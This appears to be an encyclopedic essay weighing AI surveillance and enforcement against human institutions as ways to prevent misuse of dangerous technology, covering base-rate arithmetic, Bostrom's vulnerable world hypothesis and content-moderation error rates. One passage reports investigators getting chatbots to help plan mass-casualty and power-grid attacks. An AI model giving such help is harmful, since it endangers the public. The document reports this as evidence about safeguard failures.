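# AI Protection Against Human Misuse of Technology, and Human Self-Government

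## Two ways to prevent the misuse of dangerous technology

Some technologies allow a small number of people to do great harm. A laboratory technique that helps to make vaccines can also help someone start an epidemic, and chemicals, software and general-purpose AI systems pose the same problem. Misuse here means deliberately using a technology to cause serious harm to others. Societies can try to prevent it in two broad ways. One is to have AI systems watch, restrict or report people in order to stop dangerous projects before they are completed. The other is to strengthen the laws, public bodies and defences that people already use to handle such dangers.

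In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, who worked for a food-testing laboratory in Ohio, ordered $300 worth of the bacterium that causes plague from the American Type Culture Collection, a large repository of microorganisms in Maryland, and received it by mail. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*, he had falsely claimed to own a laboratory. He might have kept the vials if he had been more patient. HeraldNet later reported that he telephoned a few days after ordering to ask about his shipment, and the employee who took the call grew suspicious and alerted the authorities. Police seized the bacteria while they were still freeze-dried and harmless.

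Harris said that he needed them for a book on defence against biological warfare. The Washington Post's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reported that he pleaded guilty to a single count of wire fraud and received 18 months' probation. Plague killed about a quarter of Europe's population in the Middle Ages, but antibiotics now treat it, and an Ohio health official thought the immediate danger small. The gap in the law was more worrying. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, the country then had no licensing, registration, safety or reporting requirements for people who transferred dangerous pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* describes how Congress ordered rules for such transfers in 1996 and extended them to possession and use after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Anyone who wants access to the listed agents must now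 pass an FBI security check.

Today, AI systems could hinder someone trying to build a pandemic virus at several points. A chatbot could decline to explain the method. The company that runs it could notice a pattern over weeks of questions, close the account and call the police. Software at a DNA manufacturer could compare the order with the genomes of known viruses. All of these barriers sometimes fail. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that US federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid. *AI Bioweapons* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which 36 of 38 companies shipped DNA of the 1918 influenza virus to MIT researchers.

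Human institutions could also stop the same person at a laboratory that has to account for its stocks, through a colleague who reports something odd, or at the border. After a release, doctors could limit the harm by recognising an unusual disease early. These safeguards can fail too. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) points out that US border agents can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it. The difficulty of the work also provides some protection. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the virologist Gustavo Palacios compared working with a virus to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together, which he doubted an amateur could do. He was more worried about what AI could do for people who already have technical training.

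### Protective oversight and self-government

Protective oversight is the use of AI to monitor, restrict or report people in order to prevent misuse of dangerous technology. The capacity for self-government is a people's ability to understand its problems, decide what to do about them, act on the decision and correct its mistakes. In the plague case, this capacity worked, but slowly. An employee noticed something, police acted, legislators found a gap in the rules, and their successors tightened the rules again after a worse attack. Resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm without having identified the attacker beforehand, is also part of this capacity. Antibiotics would have provided it if nobody had caught Harris.

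Protective oversight is easy to confuse with human oversight of AI because the terms are similar. In human oversight of AI, people test, monitor and if necessary shut down AI systems, whereas in protective oversight an AI system monitors people. A single programme can involve both. For example, if an AI system flags suspicious customers and an employee checks each flag, the system oversees the customers and the employee oversees the system. Good human control over the AI is not enough to show that the customers should accept the arrangement, since the people in control may be a company or a police force over which the customers have no say.

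### A scale of intervention

Public health ethics already has a way of ordering measures by how much they intrude. The "intervention ladder" in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Ethics tools for decision makers* runs from doing nothing, at the bottom, to removing choice altogether, at the top. A comparable scale for protective oversight has six steps:

1. Refusing help. A chatbot declines to explain how to make a pathogen spread more easily. The person who asked loses an answer and nothing else.
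2. Removing content. A platform deletes instructions that somebody posted, which also affects everyone who would have read them.
3. Checking purchases. A seller screens the order or the buyer before shipping. This works best at a chokepoint, a step that nearly every dangerous project must pass and where somebody can check it.
4. Reporting users. A company tells the police or another authority about a user; such a report is a referral. The consequences can now include a search or an arrest, and the company no longer controls them.
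5. Watching everyone. Systems scan the messages, movements or purchases of a whole population without prior suspicion of anybody.
6. Enforcing without a human decision. An AI guardian, which is a proposed kind of AI, would have the power to stop people from doing certain things without asking a human each time. It might freeze a bank account or lock a laboratory machine.

These steps overlap more than a list suggests. A company that wants its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests will usually run a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on every request, so refusal already involves monitoring everyone who uses that product. Population-wide monitoring differs mainly in that people cannot escape it by changing products. More intrusive measures do not necessarily protect better. Checking purchases of something attackers need and cannot easily get another way may stop more attacks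 than putting a camera on every street.

A ladder of this kind also has a built-in bias. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticises the Nuffield version for assuming that people have the most autonomy when nobody intervenes, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which an intervention can also add to autonomy. The same criticism applies to the six steps, which leave out measures that would protect people while restricting hardly anyone, such as faster vaccine production or better-trained border inspectors. Somebody who compares only those steps will overlook much of what self-government can offer.

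### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

Every measure on the scale above outright refusal depends on telling dangerous people from harmless ones. A screening system can flag a harmless person, order or message (a false positive) or miss a real threat (a false negative). Its operator can usually reduce false negatives by making the system quicker to raise an alarm, but this produces more false positives, and making it slower has the opposite effect.

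How much a flag is worth depends on a further quantity, the base rate: the share of real threats among everything that the system screens. Call the base rate *p*, the share of threats that the system catches *s*, and the false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless cases that it flags anyway, *f*. Real threats that the system flags then make up *ps* of all cases, and harmless cases that it flags make up (1 − *p*)*f*. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real threats, is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

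precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In a hypothetical example, a system screens one billion people, of whom 1,000 are plotting an attack, so *p* is one in a million. It catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be impressive. Human reviewers then check every flag, keeping 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones.

| | Plotters | Innocent people | Share who are plotters |
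|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| After AI screening | 990 | 999,999 | about 0.1% |
| After human review | 891 | about 10,000 | about 8% |

After the AI screening, about one flag in a thousand is correct. The review raises this to roughly one in twelve, but it also clears 99 plotters the AI had flagged. If each flag took a quarter of an hour to review, a million of them would occupy about 125 full-time staff for a year, which a large state could easily afford. The 10,000 innocent people still on the list are the harder problem, at least if the next step is a police raid.

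Catching more plotters would barely improve precision. If *s* rose to 100%, the system would flag ten more plotters, and precision would stay at about 0.1%. Precision depends far more on the false-positive rate, *f*, which would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million for half the flags to be right.

The review stage in the example is probably too good. It assumes that reviewers make their own mistakes and do not repeat the machine's, though both may stumble over the same ambiguous message. People also become worse at finding things that they seldom see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the cases contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute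 the effect mainly to a shift in judgement: the eye remains as able to detect the target, but searchers demand more evidence before they report one. These were visual tasks such as baggage screening, so the figures may not transfer to reading chat logs. If they did, reviewers would discard 297 of the 990 plotters, and 307 of the original 1,000 would go free. (Precision might hold up, since cautious searchers usually raise fewer false alarms as well.)

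In *Data Mining for Terrorists*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2006) made the base-rate argument against searching bulk data for terrorists. He counted events instead of people, with ten real plots among a trillion emails, calls and purchases a year. A system that wrongly flagged one event in a hundred would produce 27 million false leads a day for the police. Schneier argued that automated screening works well for credit card fraud because thieves misuse about 1% of cards each year, they tend to shop in recognisable ways, and a false alarm requires only a phone call.

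The contrast suggests two ways to make screening useful. One is to screen a group in which threats are more common. With the error rates of the invented example, precision rises from 0.1% to 9% if one person in 10,000 is a plotter, to about half at one in 1,000, and to 91% at one in 100. This is the statistical case for chokepoints and for starting from evidence about particular people, as Jonas and Harper recommend in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*. The other way is to attach only mild consequences to a flag. A million false positives in a billion people would be tolerable if each led to one extra question from a chatbot, but indefensible if each led to a police visit or to automatic punishment by an AI guardian. So the higher steps on the scale need far better precision than the lower ones, and precision is hardest to get when watching everyone,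 because the base rate is lowest.

Nobody knows the base rate for catastrophic plots. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, calls the record "a history of hype" and thinks that US officials would have been more sceptical after the attacks of September 2001 if they had known it better. A low rate in the past is some evidence for a low rate now, though weaker evidence if AI is making such plots easier to carry out. Screening could still be worthwhile at a low rate, because catching one plotter who could kill millions might justify a very large number of false alarms.

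The formula also assumes that every case is either a threat or harmless, but in biology the distinction is often unclear. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes searching 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. Even in this preselected group, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable potential for both medicine and weapons, and Anthropic concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such highly technical work.

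### Objections that accuracy does not answer

Even a system that never made a mistake would leave open the question of who may use it, and on whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with people against their will on the ground that they will be better off for it. Stopping someone who is planning harm in order to protect others does not fit that definition, but restraining a whole population because it cannot be trusted with its own inventions comes close.

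Legitimacy is an authority's right to make and enforce rules, as distinct from its power to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) likewise treats authority as a right to rule. AI companies have the power to block users, and Gounder (2026) observes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked users voluntarily, without legal guardrails. Some philosophers would object even to a well-behaved overseer, because people would still be subject to a power that can interfere at will, whether or not it ever does. They call this domination.

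Other problems may develop over time. A monitoring system may come to be used for purposes it wasn't created for (mission creep). It may also lead to lock-in, a state that later people can no longer change, though one definition quoted in *What is lock-in* requires only that some property of the world will very probably last for a very long time. People may also become so dependent on the system that they can no longer do its work themselves. If a supplier of microorganisms had automated its telephone line and order checks for twenty years, it might have no employee left who could tell that a caller like Harris sounded suspicious.

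### Most proposals mix the two

Nearly all proposals for AI oversight include laws, and nearly all proposals for public institutions include some monitoring. The American pathogen rules, for example, came from an elected legislature and work partly by checking individuals against FBI records. Schneier criticized data mining but wanted investigators to keep using computers, with people deciding whom to investigate.

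The mix of the two approaches that a person prefers probably depends more on expectations than on values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse podcast guests' arguments about whether AI threatens human existence, and found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Podcast guests are an unusual group and their debate is only related to this one, but the same pattern is plausible here. Someone who expects that amateurs will soon be able to build a pandemic virus will tolerate more monitoring than someone who agrees with Palacios about the watch.

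In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen tries to combine the two approaches where they seem furthest apart. He responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that some future invention could devastate civilisation unless states become able to intercept anyone preparing to use it. Nielsen is very reluctant to accept such a regime, and asks whether people could instead design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plots while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those of today. He offers no design, but he is hopeful because, he argues, most existing surveillance systems developed with little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among bodies with different motives, so even obvious improvements remain untried.

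## The argument that dangerous technology requires preventive control

Nielsen was responding to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a widely cited argument for watching everyone. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than particularly careful technology policy.

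His main example is an alternative history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept such a secret for long. Other physicists would have discovered it too, and a ban on nuclear research would have made every dismissed student wonder why. A government could have started confiscating glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but physicists learned that only after Szilard had thought of the chain reaction.

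The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

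- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

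He then distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | How the harm comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain strong incentives to use a devastating weapon | A nuclear stand-off in which whoever strikes first survives |
| 2b | Very many people profit from an act that does slight damage, and the damage adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases |
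| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people cause the disaster by accident | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" |

Only type 1 vulnerabilities strongly justify watching individuals. States can punish polluters after the fact. In a nuclear stand-off the danger comes from governments, and Bostrom thinks that stronger domestic control could as easily increase that danger as reduce it. In a type 0 disaster nobody intends the harm, so surveillance would have no plot to uncover.

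Whether a technology falls under type 1 depends on how easy it is to use and on how much harm one use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

### The four remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two can help only a little. Stopping all invention would be nearly impossible and a catastrophe in itself. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones is worth trying, but it would mostly delay the danger.

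He also claims that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation might be one, a thousand, or anything in between. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, halving helps in 5% to 10% of cases.

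He also finds secrecy, control of materials and deterrence inadequate as general solutions. Other people rediscover secrets, the materials may already be everywhere, and some attackers don't mind getting caught. That leaves policing good enough to intercept nearly anyone who starts preparing an attack, and global governance strong enough to make every state provide it.

### The worn monitoring device

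To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. AI classifies what the wearer is doing, including hand movements and nearby objects, and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station. A human "freedom officer" then watches and listens, and decides what to do. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. An arrest may follow if the wearer ignores repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people watch the officers for abuse. (Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder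 of the other uses for such a system.)

He writes that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. For eight billion people, that is roughly $1.1 trillion a year. He does not estimate what the tags and officers would cost, though he expects falling prices for cameras, storage and computing to make the scheme affordable soon.

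The base-rate problem would recur here on a very large scale. Suppose the AI wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day. Officers would have to check eight million feeds daily, and the average person would hear from an officer about every three years. At a quarter of an hour per feed, this would require about 250,000 officers a day, which a world government could manage. A false alarm might lead to no more than a question for the wearer, but Bostrom also considers harsher policies, such as locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few great cities had been lost, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

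### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom concludes that general protection against black balls would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. This gives people a reason to favour developing both, though the reason is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. Ćirković observes in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that some critics have misunderstood Bostrom, and that the measures he discusses grow more oppressive only in proportion to the threat.

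He does not settle whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also leaves open whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable, all things considered. He mentions that they could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people guarded and conventional, but he does not weigh these dangers against the benefits.

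The misreading is understandable, because his opening summary for policymakers says that a general capacity to handle such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and a hurried reader can miss the condition. He also argues against waiting for a threat to appear, since a method might spread within days of its discovery, whereas the system would take years to build. A society might therefore build it early and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism" and a risk that someone would activate the system. He would start with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and DNA synthesis by a few closely monitored providers.

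### Many people with a small chance each

A short calculation shows how rare attackers can still produce a high risk. Let *N* be the number of people who are able to cause a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *q*)^*N*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

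In an invented example, a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in any year. This averages one attack a year, but some years have several and others none, so the chance of at least one attack in a given year is 63%. If the police stop a share *s* of attempts, each person's yearly chance of carrying out an attack falls from *q* to *q*(1 − *s*). Stopping 99% of attempts reduces the yearly risk to about 1%, but the chance of at least one attack over a century is still 63%.

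The result depends heavily on *q* and *s*. With a million capable people, the yearly risk is:

| Chance per person per year (*q*) | No attempts stopped | 90% stopped | 99% stopped | 99.9% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

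Halving the number of attackers halves the risk in the bottom row of this table, but in the top row, where ten attacks a year would otherwise occur, it still leaves a risk above 99%. The case for near-total interception, rather than decent precautions, therefore depends on there being a fairly large number of attackers. If they are very rare, background checks and careful suppliers could remove much of the danger.

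The risk also depends on whether people act independently. Suppose the million people belong to 1,000 groups of 1,000, and each group acts together or not at all. If each person's chance of taking part stays at one in a million, the yearly risk falls from 63% to 0.1%, because a thousand people now attack together once in a thousand years, on average. Uncertainty about *q* also lowers the risk. If there is a 10% chance that *q* is one in 100,000 and a 90% chance that it is zero, its average is still one in a million, but the risk for the coming year is 10%.

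Differences between known individuals have the opposite effect and raise the risk. If one person in a million is certain to attack and the others will not, the average chance is still one in a million, but the risk is 100%. The share stopped, *s*, may also fall. If attackers learn from each other what the monitors overlook, and *s* drops from 99% to 90%, the risk in the main example rises from 1% to 9.5%.

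The physician Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to ask why astronomers see no other civilisations. In his model the first attack destroys a civilisation, so the chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *q*)^(*Ny*), and half of all civilisations perish within about 0.7/(*Nq*) years. To estimate how many people might soon have the necessary skills, he counted the names on scientific papers about genetic techniques and found about 1.56 million over eight years, including about 180,000 that appeared on five or more papers. If only 10,000 people could end civilisation, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a year, the risk of its ending would reach 1% in about ten years.

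The number of authors is evidence of how many people have the skill, and probably overestimates even that, since Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms today. His values for *q* are assumptions. They cover folly, incompetence and unsafe design as well as malice, and a system that looks for plots would miss many accidents.

### How many people want mass death

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He offers no count, but he points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He also says that malicious hackers show many of the relevant motives, though he expects far fewer people to be willing to use a nuclear bomb than to hack maliciously.

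The obvious objection is that hardly anyone has attempted bioterrorism. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* agrees that it has been extremely rare, but attributes this mostly to technical limits and holds that many people would be motivated if the means were widely available. The historical record fits either a lack of means or a lack of motive, because people who want to attack but are unable to look much like people who don't want to. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that it is harder still to know whether AI is lowering them. The rarity of past attacks therefore puts only a loose limit on *q*.

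A single number also doesn't reflect differences in motive. A group that uses violence to win territory or free prisoners may respond to deterrence or negotiation, and would gain little from killing its own supporters. People who want mass death for its own sake don't respond to either, but they are presumably fewer and may find it harder to recruit skilled help. Bostrom can reply that even a few would be enough if one person could cause mass death alone.

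The formula also treats all capable people alike. *Who Should We Fear More* presents a model in which an attack requires a series of steps, actors differ enormously in power, and more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step. The likely culprit is then a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. To use invented numbers, an actor with a 90% chance at each step completes ten steps 35% of the time, while one with a 10% chance does so once in ten billion attempts. With only two steps, the figures are 81% and 1%, so a successful attack can easily be more likely to come from a large number of weak actors than from a few strong ones. In the paper's model, too, weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls.

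The number of steps is therefore one of the main points in dispute. While an attack remains long and difficult, the threat may come from governments and well-funded groups. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes two specialists, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that concern about AI and pandemics centres on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and terrorist groups. State surveillance of citizens would do little to stop a state from building the weapon itself. Bostrom assigns that problem to global governance, which he thinks is much further off than effective surveillance.

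### Whether such a technology exists

Nielsen describes these technologies as "recipes for ruin" that are simple, cheap, immensely destructive and nearly ungovernable. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation almost inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. He once held the friendly view implicitly but now doubts it. In his experience, many technology enthusiasts take it for granted.

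A tempting argument for the friendly view is that if ruin were easy, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replies that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the matter can search for the dangerous ones directly. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they knew enough chemistry to produce a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them might set the whole surface alight. (Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.)

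The example shows that a vulnerable world could look safe to the people living in it, but not how likely it is that ours is vulnerable. Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies and the circumstances in which people will meet them. For example, a pathogen that causes a pandemic in one population may do little in another that already has immunity. It therefore seems unjustified to be confident that our world is vulnerable, or that it isn't. The strength of Bostrom's reason for surveillance depends on how likely it is that our world is vulnerable.

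Ćirković would try to reduce the uncertainty before building any policing system. He criticises Bostrom for treating invention as nearly random, and proposes a map of possible technologies that would show which lines of research lead towards black balls, so that people could avoid them. He argues that a good mechanic can find the fault in a car without examining every part, because the mechanic knows roughly how the parts depend on one another. He concedes that we are far from a comprehensive map.

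A good map of dangerous technologies would also be dangerous, because it would be a guide to the easiest ways of destroying civilisation. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself increase risk by producing hazardous information, and such a guide would be an extreme case. Nielsen is tempted to prove that a recipe for ruin exists, but thinks scientists ought to resist that temptation. Coarse mapping might still work, for instance by warning funders away from a whole field without naming the method that makes it dangerous.

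### Whether defence keeps pace

Vaccines, protective equipment or better treatments might make a dangerous pathogen manageable without anyone watching potential attackers. Bostrom allows for this, since he counts a vulnerability as closed once people can afford adequate protection. But he also defines a type 1 technology as one that makes devastation extremely likely under present conditions, so a virus that masks and vaccines would contain was never a black ball. This makes his claim that a black ball calls for something drastic almost true by definition. The open question is whether any technology meets that definition after defenders have done their best.

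Sotos gives several reasons to expect defence to lag. Besides inventing a remedy, defenders must detect the attack, identify the agent, and then test, manufacture and distribute the remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. Attackers can also switch to a new weapon once defenders have countered the old one. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, the danger could last a million years. Faster progress in every field would help only partly. It might bring the antidote sooner after the weapon, but the antidote may still have to reach everyone after a single use of the weapon in one place.

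Even so, Sotos recommends much more work on defence. In his model, defence reduces *N*, the number of people whose attack would succeed, without anyone having to identify them.

### Whether the remedy adds to the danger

Oppression might also create attackers. Ćirković calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy civilisation. Surveillance that gradually became totalitarian could then produce more such people, which would create demand for still more surveillance. He therefore wants governments to give extra priority to preventing totalitarianism, because this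 would also reduce catastrophic risk.

His evidence is a novel and the scholarly literature on totalitarian movements, neither of which shows how large the effect would be. But the formula implies that a system that stops a share *s* of attempts would increase successful attacks only if it multiplied *q* by more than 1/(1 − *s*). If it stops 99% of attempts, it would have to make people more than a hundred times as likely to attack. If it stops half, doubling the number of attempts would cancel the benefit. Ćirković's worry is thus much more serious for systems that miss many attempts, as every real system probably would at first.

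The people who run the system might also cause a catastrophe themselves, such as by using it to make a tyranny permanent. How much of this risk is worth accepting again depends on how high the risk is without the system. If attacks would otherwise have a 63% chance of devastating the world each year, even a dangerous system could be an improvement. If that chance is 1%, stopping every attack lowers the yearly risk by only one percentage point, so a system with more than a 1% yearly chance of producing something equally bad makes matters worse. Bostrom replies that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a more brutal one from being built during a crisis. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, an idea similar to Nielsen's beneficial surveillance. Neither has shown that such a design would withstand a government determined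 to get around it.

Partial coverage would weaken the case further. If the system stopped 99% of attempts among 90% of capable people, and none among the remaining 10%, who live in countries that refuse to join, the risk in the main example would be about 10% a year instead of 1%. It would be higher if attackers moved to those countries. This is why Bostrom says that even one state without adequate controls would be unacceptable for a pathogen that could kill billions. He notes that the hypothesis is compatible with one dominant superpower imposing the controls on everyone else. But a government with the power to prevent disasters may lack the will to do so, and it may prefer to use that power for something else.

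*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the killing of all humanity can be prevented only if the power to prevent it exists somewhere, whether in one place or spread among many. Where to place that power is a political choice, which the paper leaves open. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that cites Bostrom, likewise leaves unanswered how little intervention in other countries, such as AI-enabled surveillance, would be enough to keep the world stable. It adds that if a US national project to build advanced AI succeeded, people could leave the question to future superintelligent systems.

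## Automated content moderation and its alternatives

Large social media platforms already monitor posts somewhat as Bostrom's monitoring stations would monitor behaviour. Software examines uploads, acts on some and passes some to human reviewers. Most violations are far less serious than a plot to kill millions, but they are common enough for platforms to estimate how often their moderation decisions are wrong. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish such estimates.

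### The path of a post

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three technologies for finding violations. Rate limits restrict how quickly an account can post, which hinders bots. Matching software compares uploads against text, images, audio and video that Meta has already judged to break its rules, and usually removes exact or nearly exact copies. AI classifiers estimate how likely a post is to violate a particular policy, so they can also catch new material. Depending on the result, the system may leave the post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer.

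Matching is the simplest of these methods, but one wrong entry in the database affects every copy of an image. Meta's database of banned images once included a political cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man with batons, and the system flagged the cartoon whenever anyone posted it. According to The Verge Today's *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups*, 215 people appealed and 98% of them won. Meta still left the image in the database until the Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that Meta funds, took up the case. Meta now monitors how often appeals succeed and rechecks a database entry if the rate looks abnormal.

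A user whose post is removed by Meta can ask the company for another review. In the first half of 2025, the median decision on such complaints took 0.9 hours. If Meta stands by the removal, a user in the EU can turn to an independent dispute body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, takes 65 days on average to decide a case, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), and platforms don't have to follow its decisions. It also relies on platforms to supply the disputed content. In 72% of its more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, the platform had not done so, and the centre found for the user by default without judging the post.

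The rules come mostly from the companies. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier gives each post a score, and the platform has to choose the score at which it removes a post. In the example below, 1,000 out of a million posts break the rules. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

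| Removal threshold | Violations removed | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 100 | 2,000 | 31% |
| Medium | 700 | 300 | 175 | 80% |
| High | 500 | 500 | 20 | 96% |

Raising the threshold from low to high spares 1,980 harmless posts and lets through 400 more violations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *W* be the harm of wrongly removing a post, *H* the harm of wrongly leaving one up, and *p* the probability that a particular post breaks the rules. Removing it does less expected harm than leaving it up if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means that

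*p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

If wrongly removing a post is as bad as leaving a violation up, the platform should remove anything that is more likely than not a violation. If leaving a violation up is nine times as bad, it should remove anything with more than a 10% chance of being one. A platform may therefore want a low threshold for terrorist recruitment and a high one for rude language. It can also reduce the harm of wrongful removals, for example by having a person review posts before they are removed.

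### How often platforms are wrong

Meta estimates its precision by having people recheck samples of removed content. Two reviewers may label the same item, with a third to break ties (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in twelve was a mistake.

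Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at about one in ten removals but fewer than one in 1,000 posts. But people posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, so even one wrongful removal in 10,000 posts would mean tens of millions of mistakes. Software faults can also cause sudden increases in errors. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

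Precision does not reveal how much a system misses. For that, the relevant measure is recall, the share of real violations that it catches. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight platforms reported under the EU law for their automated systems in the second half of 2025. Five of them were:

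| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 86.4% | 0.15% |

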